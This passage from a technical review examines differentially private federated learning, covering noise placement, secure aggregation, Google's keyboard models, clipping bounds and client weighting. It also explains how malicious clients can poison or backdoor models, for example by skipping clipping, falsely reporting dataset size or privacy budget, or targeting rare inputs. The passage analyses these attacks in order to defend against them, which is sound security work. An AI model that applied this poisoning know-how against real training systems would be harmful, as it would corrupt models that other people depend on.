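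The accuracies for large rounds are estimates. To save computation, McMahan and colleagues trained with 100 users per round and added the noise that a larger round would have had in its average. To check this method, they trained one model with 1,250 users per round, and its accuracy curve nearly matched that of a 100-user model with equal noise. Matching the non-private model's accuracy at an ε of 4.6 would take about 60 times as much computation, mainly because each round needs 50 times as many users.

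The experiment provides little evidence about imbalance, because every user had the same amount of text, 1,600 words. McMahan and colleagues did check whether noise made the model favour common words, by counting how many of the model's ten best guesses were among the 10, 50 or 100 most frequent words. Noise barely changed these counts until it was strong enough to make the model worse overall. Because the counts only measure which words the model suggests, they could miss a loss of accuracy on rare words.

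Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, tested adding noise at aggregation when labels were unevenly spread across clients. Each client had 600 handwritten digits, mostly of only two kinds. They set ε = 8 and stopped training when the privacy loss reached a fixed limit.

| Clients in total | Average per round | Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, no privacy | 100 | 380 | 97% |
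| 100 | 50 | 11 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 220 | 54 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 508 | 412 | 96% |

With 100 clients, half took part in each round on average, so sampling did little to reduce the privacy loss, and training had to stop after 11 rounds. The larger groups had less noise in the average and could train for longer. The benefit of having more clients may be greater than it appears from the accuracies, because the smallest group had the loosest δ, 0.001, compared with 0.000001 for the largest.

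The digits were balanced overall, so about a fifth of the clients held each one. Geyer and colleagues had only 60,000 images, so they repeated them to supply more clients. With 10,000 clients, each image appeared about 100 times. The experiment shows that having many clients can overcome the noise when clients hold different classes and each class is common, but it did not test a class that only a few clients held.

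Geyer and colleagues suggest starting with few clients per round and adding more as training continues. Early on, clients' updates are large and similar, so a few represent the rest well. Later updates are smaller and differ more between clients, so the server needs more of them to outweigh the noise. This also suggests that learning a rare class late in training depends particularly on having many clients per round.

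Their paper gives the variance of the noise in the average as S²σ²/m, where m is the number of clients in the round and σ is the noise multiplier. But dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², so larger rounds help more than that formula implies.

*Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (2025) compares adding noise at aggregation with adding it at the clients as the share of clients in each round grows. Larger rounds led to higher accuracy with aggregation-level noise but could lead to lower accuracy with client-side noise. The paper attributes this loss to noise accumulating across clients. Noise does accumulate in the sum of the updates, but if the server averages them, the noise should fall as 1/√K for K clients in a round, so accumulation wouldn't explain the loss.

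### Does this help with imbalanced data?

Two surveys extend this general advantage to imbalanced data. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) says that differential privacy greatly reduces accuracy on imbalanced data, and that applying it during aggregation overcomes this "to some extent". *Federated Learning* (2024) says that the same change "might greatly assist".

The arithmetic supports the cautious version of this claim, but there doesn't appear to be a direct test of it. Such a test would compare the two places where noise can be added, while protecting the same unit in both cases and varying how rare a class is. Naseri and colleagues' comparison protected different units in the two cases and didn't vary the imbalance.

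Results from small groups of clients suggest that adding noise at aggregation isn't enough alone. Geyer and colleagues lost 19 percentage points of accuracy with 100 clients, even though the server added the noise only once. Banse and colleagues saw accuracy on handwritten digits fall by about 20 per cent with clipping and noise, although the data was evenly shuffled, and found small datasets even more sensitive. They suggested that more clients might be needed to average out the noise.

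### Central-level accuracy without a trusted server

A server that adds the noise normally sees every update first, so clients have to trust it. Secure aggregation avoids this by letting the clients add the noise in small shares. Each client's share is zS/√K, or 0.1 for 100 clients with S = z = 1.

Kairouz and colleagues call their version of this method the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism. Secure aggregation works with whole numbers that wrap around after a maximum, as hours do on a clock, so the updates need some preparation:

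1. Each client clips its update to length S and multiplies it by a large number, so that rounding will lose little.
2. The client applies a random rotation that spreads the update evenly over its parameters. All clients use the same rotation, so the server can undo it later.
3. The client rounds every parameter at random to a neighbouring whole number. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30 per cent and 42 otherwise, which keeps the average correct. If rounding makes the update too long, the client tries again.
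4. The client adds whole-number noise from a discrete version of the Gaussian distribution.
5. Secure aggregation hides each message under a random mask. The masks cancel in the sum, and the server reverses the rotation and scaling.

The sum of discrete Gaussian draws isn't exactly a discrete Gaussian, whereas ordinary Gaussian draws do add up to another Gaussian. Kairouz and colleagues proved that the difference is tiny for practical amounts of noise and included it in the privacy calculation.

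The method was tested on handwritten characters from 3,400 people and on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Both datasets have natural label skew and quantity imbalance. With up to 16 bits per parameter, the models performed essentially as well as those trained with noise added by a trusted server, apart from a slight gap in one of the strictest settings for the characters. Clients with imbalanced data can therefore hide their updates without losing the accuracy of aggregation-level noise. The experiments compared overall performance and didn't include full client-side noise, so they don't measure how much accuracy a rare class regains.

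Only the noise from trustworthy clients counts towards the privacy guarantee, so if some clients may drop out or withhold their noise, each client has to add somewhat more, as in *DP-BREM*. Sampling clients still doesn't reduce the privacy loss to the server, even though the server sees only sums, because it knows which clients took part in each one.

### Why hidden updates need a proof of length

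Secure aggregation also prevents the server from measuring or clipping individual updates. In the method just described, clients clip their own updates, and an attacker can skip this step. If one of 100 clients sends an update of length 100, the server cannot tell which client sent it and may not notice anything unusual in the sum. The limit of mS/K on the attackers' influence no longer holds, and model replacement becomes possible again.

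The wrap-around limits the sum far too loosely to stop an attack. Kairouz and colleagues choose the range so that honest sums rarely wrap around. With their setting of three standard deviations and 100 clients, the range allows a sum of length 300S or more, while 100 honest clients can together produce at most 100S.

To restore the limit, each client has to prove that its hidden update is no longer than S. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it. The proof has to apply to the update before the client adds noise, because a limit loose enough for honest noisy messages would again let attackers send far longer updates. The client might also have to prove that it generated its noise correctly, since an attacker could otherwise disguise a harmful update as noise.

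An attacker who skips clipping doesn't weaken the privacy of honest clients, because their updates are still clipped. A system can therefore keep its full privacy guarantee while losing its protection against poisoning. Even without secure aggregation, published algorithms often leave clipping to the client, as McMahan and colleagues do, so the server has to clip the updates again to limit attackers.

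### Correlated noise in Google's keyboard

McMahan and colleagues assume in their privacy calculations that the server picks clients at random. Phones train only when charging and on a suitable network, so a company training a keyboard model can't choose them freely. Google therefore uses DP-FTRL (Differentially Private Follow-the-Regularized-Leader), which still adds noise at aggregation but correlates the noise between rounds so that much of it later cancels.

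The original version groups the rounds into a tree, with blocks of one, two, four and so on, and adds noise to the sum of the updates in each block. To get the total after seven rounds, it adds up the noisy sums for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7. The total contains three draws of noise instead of seven, but each draw has to be larger because every update is in several blocks.

Over 1,024 rounds, each update is in 11 blocks, so the noise on each block has to be √11, or about 3.3, times zS. The total after any round uses at most 10 blocks, so its noise is at most √10 × 3.3, or about 10.5, times zS. Independent noise would reach √1,024, or 32, times zS for the same protection, assuming that each client takes part once and that random sampling gives no benefit. When a client takes part several times, the privacy loss is smaller if those rounds are few and far apart, so Google puts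 a timer on each phone to enforce a gap between them.

Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) announced the first keyboard model trained this way, which suggested the next word to people typing in Spanish. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) gives the model's privacy loss as ρ = 0.81 under a related definition, zero-concentrated differential privacy, where smaller values are again stricter. By 2023, Google required differential privacy for all new federated training of the keyboard's language models.

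*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for more than twenty such models. Each round had at least 6,500 phones, with z = 7. With 6,500 phones, the noise in the average was 7S/6,500, or about 0.001S. If each phone had added noise of 7S to its own update, the noise in the average would have been 81 times as large.

In tests on several keyboard tasks, 500 phones with a noise multiplier (z) of 0.54 gave about the same accuracy as 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7. The noise in the average is the same, but the larger round provides much better privacy. A multiplier of 7 also limits how far one phone can push the model in any round to a seventh of the noise, provided the clipping bound is enforced.

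The table gives some of the results for next-word suggestion models, with each model's accuracy relative to the model it replaced. The first four replaced neural networks trained without differential privacy, and the last two replaced simpler models based on short word sequences.

| Language | Phones, estimated | Most rounds for one phone | ρ | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English | 13 million | 7 | 1.31 | +0.11% |
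| US English, secure aggregation | 15 million | 2 | 0.25 | +0.15% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 16.6 million | 3 | 0.45 | +0.29% |
| Indian English | 7.7 million | 6 | 1.14 | +0.40% |
| German | 3.2 million | 4 | 0.48 | +12.49% |
| European Portuguese | 0.8 million | 8 | 1.86 | +7.82% |

Google's private models were about as accurate as its non-private ones, although US users picked the suggested words 0.3 to 0.4 per cent less often. Google first trained the private models on public web pages, which may have offset some of the accuracy lost to the noise. In the runs with secure aggregation, phones hid their individual updates, but the server added the noise, so users had to trust the server to add it.

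Privacy guarantees were weaker for languages with fewer phones. So few phones were set to European Portuguese that one could take part in training again after only 54 rounds, compared with 909 for Brazilian Portuguese, and ρ was about four times as high for European Portuguese. The published accuracies are averages for each language, so they don't show whether people with an unusual dialect or vocabulary lost accuracy.

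Xu and colleagues also report ε for seven models that rank candidate words while people type. It ranged from 5.13 to 9.56 with δ = 10<sup>−10</sup>, and all seven models improved on the ones they replaced. In a talk on this work, *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu describes an ε of 10 as a reasonable guarantee and 1 as a strong one. Even 5.13 is generally too high for the certificates against poisoning discussed earlier.

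Newer versions replace the tree with a better way of correlating the noise. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, report that the tree adds considerably more noise than necessary. Their alternative, BLT, keeps a few running records of past noise. On a public benchmark and four keyboard tasks, it essentially matched the best earlier methods, which need more memory and heavy computation beforehand. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) explains that BLT's work per round depends on the size of the model and the number of records, and does not grow with the number of rounds.

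### Losses that remain

Adding noise at aggregation does not itself change the clipping bias described earlier, but the lower noise lets the operator reduce that bias by raising the clipping bound S. With 100 clients and z = 1, raising S from 1 to 4 increases aggregation-level noise in the average from 0.01 to 0.04, still less than the 0.1 that client-side noise produces with S = 1. A large federated system can therefore clip much less and still have less noise than it would with client-side noise, although a higher bound also lets attackers shift the average further.

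A small group of organisations has much less room for this. In the earlier example of four hospitals, only the fourth has scans that show the disease, and a clipping bound of 1 shortened its update enough to reverse the direction of training. A bound of 4 leaves every update intact, and the average update is 0.625 in the right direction. With z = 1, however, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1 when added at aggregation and 2 when added by the clients. One round then moves the model in the right direction 73 per cent of the time with aggregation-level noise and 62 per cent with client-side noise.

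Client-level privacy, by definition, also limits what a model can learn from one hospital, however the server adds the noise. If training without the fourth hospital has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model that detects the disease reliably, then at ε = 1 including that hospital can raise the chance to at most 2.7 per cent, plus δ. If δ is negligible, the guarantee allows reliable detection in most training runs only if at least four hospitals hold such scans. Record-level privacy allows more, because the 40 scans count as 40 units instead of one.

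## Can rare classes and small clients be helped without helping attackers?

Some remedies can help rare classes and small clients without helping attackers, because they reduce the noise or make honest clients' updates more alike but give no client more influence. Others give unusual clients a higher clipping bound or a larger weight, which an attacker can also get by posing as an unusual client.

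### Why rare data look like poison

In the earlier example, 3 of 100 clients held a rare class. Suppose 3 of the others are attackers. The server then receives 94 updates that roughly agree and 6 that push in unusual directions. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that examples from under-represented groups produce larger gradients, and Hong and colleagues found the same for poisoned examples, so the server can't use either the direction or the length of an update to tell rare-class clients from attackers. The two groups differ in whether their training labels are correct, but the server never sees the labels.

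*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studied backdoors that exploit this resemblance. They target inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that hardly occur in anyone's data. In one experiment, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Honest training does little to correct this error, because few clients have examples that contradict it. The attack weakened when honest clients held some of the same pictures with the right labels, but stayed fairly strong even when they held half of them.

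They also tested what defences do to honest clients with rare data. In one test, they divided the Southwest pictures among the attacker and ten honest clients. The Krum filter never selected any of the eleven. Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates, occasionally selected some of the ten honest clients, but only in rounds that included more than one of these ten.

In another test, one honest client among 90 had 588 extra pictures of planes from a different airline, all correctly labelled. Krum blocked the backdoor but also rejected this client's updates, so the model classified its planes poorly. Without a defence, the model classified them better but also learned the backdoor.

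Noise had a similar effect. Enough of it stopped the backdoor, but as Wang and colleagues increased it, accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary planes or the whole test set.

Helping honest clients with rare data can also improve security, because their training counteracts backdoors on rare inputs. But attackers have an advantage, because they can devote their whole update to the backdoor. If the clipping bound is S and a tenth of each honest update concerns the rare planes, three honest clients contribute at most 0.3S towards the right answer, while three attackers contribute up to 3S towards the wrong one. Changing S doesn't alter that ten-to-one ratio.

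### Raising the clipping bound from 1 to 3

Suppose 100 clients join a round. Ordinary honest clients send updates of length 0.8, and a client with rare data sends one of length 3. An attacker always sends an update as long as the clipping bound allows. The table shows how far each kind of client can move the average, and the standard deviation of aggregation-level noise in any one direction.

| | S = 1, z = 1 | S = 3, z = 1 | S = 3, z = 1/3 |
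|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary client | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Client with rare data | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attacker | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Noise | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With the higher bound, the rare client's update is not clipped, and its influence relative to an ordinary client triples. If z stays the same, however, the noise also triples, so the rare client's update is no larger relative to the noise, and ordinary clients' updates are smaller relative to it. Cutting z to a third keeps the noise at 0.01, but it weakens the privacy guarantee and triples the attacker's influence relative to the noise. In every column, the attacker can have as much influence as the rare client.

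The server could instead triple the number of clients per round. With S = 3, z = 1 and 300 clients, the noise returns to 0.01, although sampling more of the population raises ε somewhat. If attackers still make up 1 per cent of clients, the round includes three of them, who can together still move the average by 0.03. Larger rounds therefore offset the extra noise from a higher bound, but a fixed share of attackers keeps the extra influence that the higher bound allows.

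This influence can determine whether an attack works. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a backdoor attack largely failed with a bound of 3 and succeeded with a bound of 5.

The benefit for a rare class can also be large. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) trained a digit classifier on a single computer with record-level privacy. The rare class was the digit 8, with only 500 training images. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with training without privacy. Every private model had an ε of 6.55.

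| Clipping bound | All digits | 2s | Rare 8s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 68.1 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Separate bound for each digit | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

Raising the clipping bound from 1 to 3 reduced the accuracy loss on the 8s by 48 points. Part of this gain probably came from faster learning. When clipping shortens nearly every gradient, tripling the bound triples both the gradients and the noise, which has the same effect as tripling the step size. Xu and colleagues kept the step size fixed, and their model with a bound of 1 was far from fully trained. In a similar experiment with a similar ε, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's model lost only 20 points on the 8s. An operator should therefore try a larger step size before raising the bound. A larger step size also increases an attacker's effect on the model, but it increases the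 effect of honest clients' clipped updates equally.

### Letting the bound follow the updates

A suitable bound depends on the task, and finding it by hand can take many training runs. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, introduced a bound that adjusts itself during training:

1. The server sends the selected clients the model and the current bound.
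2. Each client sends its clipped update and one extra bit, which is 1 if the update was already within the bound and 0 if it was too long.
3. The server averages the bits and adds noise, which gives an estimate b of the share of updates within the bound.
4. The server adjusts the bound for the next round:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cdot e^{-0.2\,(b - 0.5)}$$

The bound rises when more than half the updates are too long and falls when fewer than half are, so it settles near the median length. If 80 of 100 updates are too long, b is about 0.2 and the bound rises by 6 per cent. The extra bits would weaken privacy slightly, but with 100 clients per round, raising z for the updates from 1 to about 1.005 is enough to keep the same guarantee.

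Andrew and colleagues compared this method with the best fixed bound on six federated tasks. Results were nearly equal on five, but on the sixth, which used posts from Stack Overflow, the adaptive bound scored 51.5 per cent and the best fixed bound 56.1 per cent. The noise multiplier in these comparisons was at most 0.1, too low for a useful privacy guarantee. They estimate that an ε of 5 would require between 570 and 8,550 clients per round, depending on the task, from a population of a million.

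Adaptive clipping mainly saves the operator from searching for a clipping bound. The results are averages, so they don't show whether clients with rare data gained or lost. A bound at the median shortens half of all updates, probably including those from clients with rare data. Once the model has learned the common classes, ordinary updates may shrink and lower the bound, so clipping removes even more of the updates from clients with rare data.

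Clipping at a fixed quantile (the length that a fixed share of gradients stays below), such as the median, can also leave a permanent bias. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example and shows that changing the quantile during training can control the bias. In private training, a higher quantile also means more noise.

Andrew and colleagues did not test the method under poisoning, but a false bit has limited effect on the bound. If 10 of 100 clients are attackers who always report that their updates were too long, the bound settles where 50 of the 90 honest updates are within it, which is the 56th percentile instead of the median. If the bound falls late in training, when model replacement would work best, it also limits attackers more tightly.

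This protection depends on each report being a single bit. Under secure aggregation, the server can't inspect individual reports, so an attacker could send −1,000 instead of 0 and push the bound up sharply. Clients would have to prove that their hidden report is 0 or 1, just as they would have to prove the length of their hidden update.

Other ways of adjusting the bound may be easier to manipulate. In *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026), the server sets the bound using statistics on the lengths of clients' updates. If a server used the average length, one update of length 10,000 among 100 clients would raise the average by about 100 but barely change the median.

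*An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) combines secure aggregation with a clipping bound that changes by round and by layer. On a regression task, it reached the same target with an ε of about 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a fixed bound. Regression predicts numbers rather than classes, so this result doesn't show whether the method helps rare classes. The paper's abstract doesn't list attack success among its measures.

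### Separate bounds for groups and clients

Xu and colleagues' own remedy, DPSGD-F, gives each group of examples its own clipping bound. In each batch, the algorithm counts how many gradients in each group exceed a base bound S<sub>0</sub> and adds noise to the counts. The bound for group k is then

$$S_k = S_0\left(1 + \frac{\text{share of group } k \text{ above } S_0}{\text{share of all examples above } S_0}\right)$$

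If 40 per cent of all gradients exceed a base bound of 1, but 80 per cent of the rare class's gradients do, the rare class gets a bound of 3. A common class with a share near the average gets a bound of about 2. The noise must be large enough to hide an example from the class with the highest bound, so it is proportional to 3 for every class.

On the rare 8s, this reduced the loss to 4.3 points, compared with 20.1 for a single bound of 3. The highest group bound was also close to 3, so most of the difference probably came from treating the groups separately. The 2s lost half a point more than with the single bound. With a simpler method that weighted groups by size, both digits lost 15 points.

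DPSGD-F also helped on census data. In a Dutch dataset with 30,000 men and 10,000 women, it reduced the accuracy loss from 24 to 4.4 points for women and from 8.6 to 2.8 points for men. In another dataset, men were the larger group but lost more accuracy, 7.4 points to women's 2.8. DPSGD-F reduced these losses to 2.9 and 1.6 points, because it responds to the length of a group's gradients, not its size.

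These experiments included no federated clients and no poisoning. In a federated version, clients would have to report each example's group. An attacker could then assign its poisoned examples to the rare group and get the higher bound. If the backdoor aims to make the model predict the rare class, the poisoned examples already have that label.

Poisoning could also raise the bound itself. Suppose the rare group makes up 3 per cent of a batch and poisoned examples push all its gradients over the base bound, S<sub>0</sub>, while only 2 per cent of the other gradients exceed it. About 5 per cent of all gradients are then over the base bound, and the formula gives the rare group a bound of about 21 times S<sub>0</sub>. The noise for everybody rises with it. A cap on the group bounds would limit the damage, but also the help available to rare groups.

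The method from Esipova and colleagues, which shrinks all gradients by nearly the same factor, helped the rare 8s without needing group labels. But clipping limits poisoning partly by removing the extra length of poisoned gradients. A method that preserves differences in length would probably preserve some of the extra influence of poisoned gradients as well as that of rare examples.

Du, Xiang and Wu (2025), in *Mitigating Unfairness in Differentially-Private Federated Learning*, choose a clipping value for each client instead of each group, aiming for a model that works about equally well for every client. A trusted server adds the noise. They argue that fairness methods that only change the training objective are inadequate, because clipping and noise come afterwards and undo part of the correction. Their algorithm therefore sets the clipping values to balance overall error against differences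 between clients.

The variance of performance across clients fell by about 20 to 30 per cent compared with leading private methods, while average accuracy stayed almost the same. If clients' accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, a 30 per cent fall in variance would reduce it to 8.4. This gain is modest, and it is in how evenly the method performs across clients, so a rare class spread thinly over many clients might not benefit.

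A server that relaxes the clipping bound for clients the model serves badly must first identify them. An attacker trying to install a backdoor looks like one of these clients, because the model does not yet give the answers in the attacker's data. The server would again need to cap the bound, and the cap would also apply to honest clients with unusual data.

### Weights and privacy budgets

A server can also help some clients by changing their weights in the average. This is risky because the server often has to rely on what clients report about themselves. In the next table, nine honest clients each hold 100 records, have an ε of 1 and add the same amount of noise. The tenth client is an attacker.

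| Weights based on | What the attacker does | Attacker's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | – | 10% |
| Reported dataset size | Claims 10,000 records | 92% |
| Reported size, up to 1,000 records | Claims 10,000 records | 53% |
| Reported ε | Claims an ε of 10 | 53% |
| Estimated noise | Adds a tenth of the usual noise | 92% |

The server can't check a client's claim about the size of its dataset, because it never sees the data. A cap on the weights helps only if it is close to the size of an ordinary client's dataset. A false claim can also hurt honest clients when the server adds noise for client-level privacy, since the noise must hide the client with the largest weight. Andrew and colleagues weighted clients equally, but they did this to avoid another setting that is hard to choose, not to resist attackers.

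Malekmohammadi and colleagues point out that weighting clients by their reported ε gives them a reason to overstate it. Their method, Robust-HDP, instead estimates the noise from the updates, so a false report of ε has no effect. The server places the updates side by side in a table and splits the table into a simple pattern that the updates share and a remainder, which it treats as noise. It then weights each client in inverse proportion to the square of its remainder's length. They report better accuracy and faster training in a range of settings.

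However, while the method resists false reports, it gives a larger weight to a client that actually adds less noise, and an attacker can add none. If the rest of the attacker's update resembles the honest clients' updates, the attacker could get most of the total weight, as in the last row of the table.

Robust-HDP may also disadvantage rare data. Malekmohammadi and colleagues expect the split to work when clients' data are similar or moderately different. If only one hospital has scans that show a disease, the unusual part of its update may end up in the remainder, and the server would then treat it as noise and reduce the hospital's weight.

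Another option is to vary the privacy guarantee between clients. In *DP-FL* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2020), the server sets each client's privacy budget, ε, according to how unbalanced the clients' data are. The clients then train with a method that adapts their gradient steps. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on several real-world datasets.

A larger ε would let a small client add less noise, but it would also weaken the privacy guarantee for the people whose records the client holds. An attacker gains little directly from claiming a larger ε, because it can already skip client-side noise. The claim becomes dangerous if the server also uses ε to weight clients' updates.

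### Helping without giving any client more influence

When clients' data differ, each client's training steps pull the model towards its own data. Noble, Bellet and Dieuleveut (2021), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, corrected for this drift. In their method, DP-SCAFFOLD, each client keeps a record c<sub>k</sub> of the average direction of its recent steps, and the server keeps an overall record c. At every local step, the client moves the model along

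$$-\left(\text{noisy gradient} - c_k + c\right)$$

The records contain gradients, which point towards higher error, so the minus sign makes the model move the other way. Subtracting c<sub>k</sub> removes the client's usual pull, and adding c replaces it with the average pull of all clients. The records use only gradients that already contain noise, so keeping them causes no additional privacy loss.

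This might also help with clipping. In the earlier example of four hospitals, a bound of 1 reversed the direction of training because it shortened only the fourth hospital's update, from a length of 4 to 1. With accurate records, all four hospitals would each send an update of about 0.625 towards recognising the disease, so the bound would not shorten any of them.

DP-SCAFFOLD clips each example's gradient for record-level privacy and doesn't clip finished updates. Under client-level privacy, the server would also have to limit how much each hospital's record changes in a round. The fourth hospital's record might then need several rounds to reflect its full pull of 4.

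Noble and colleagues compared DP-SCAFFOLD with ordinary private federated averaging at the same ε and found that DP-SCAFFOLD's advantage was largest when the clients' data were most uneven.

| Data | ε | Gain with the most uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, 100 clients | 5 | About 20 points |
| Handwritten letters and digits, 40 clients | 5 | About 20 points |
| MNIST digits, 60 clients | 3 | About 10 points |

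The two methods performed about equally on evenly shuffled letters and digits. The real datasets had balanced classes, so the gains show that the method helps with label skew, but they don't show whether it helps a class that is rare overall. Clients held equal amounts of data, so the experiments didn't test small clients either.

How well the correction works also depends on how much local training clients do. On the artificial data at ε = 3, accuracy was 27 per cent with one local step per round, 46 per cent with five and 22 per cent with 40. The privacy limit allowed 488 rounds with five steps but only 72 with 40. The stated values of ε apply to someone who sees the shared model. The server receives individual updates, and the paper's approximate formula puts its ε about 20 times as high when there are 40 clients and a tenth of them take part in each round.

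DP-SCAFFOLD does not need a higher clipping bound or unequal weights, so it avoids the basic conflict. But each client sends a change in its record as well as a model update, and an attacker can falsify both. A false change to the record alters the overall record c, which every honest client uses in its own training. A server would need to limit both the update and the change in the record. Noble and colleagues did not test the method with malicious clients.

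Two simpler changes do more to avoid helping attackers. Adding noise once at aggregation, instead of at each client, reduces the total noise without raising any client's bound or weight. Recruiting more honest clients with rare data also helps. If 6 of 100 clients hold the rare class instead of 3, their combined influence on the model doubles, while the noise and the most influence one attacker can have stay the same. The additional correct examples would also counteract backdoors on the same inputs. However, the operator needs a way to check who joins, because an attacker could enrol many fake clients that claim to have rare data.
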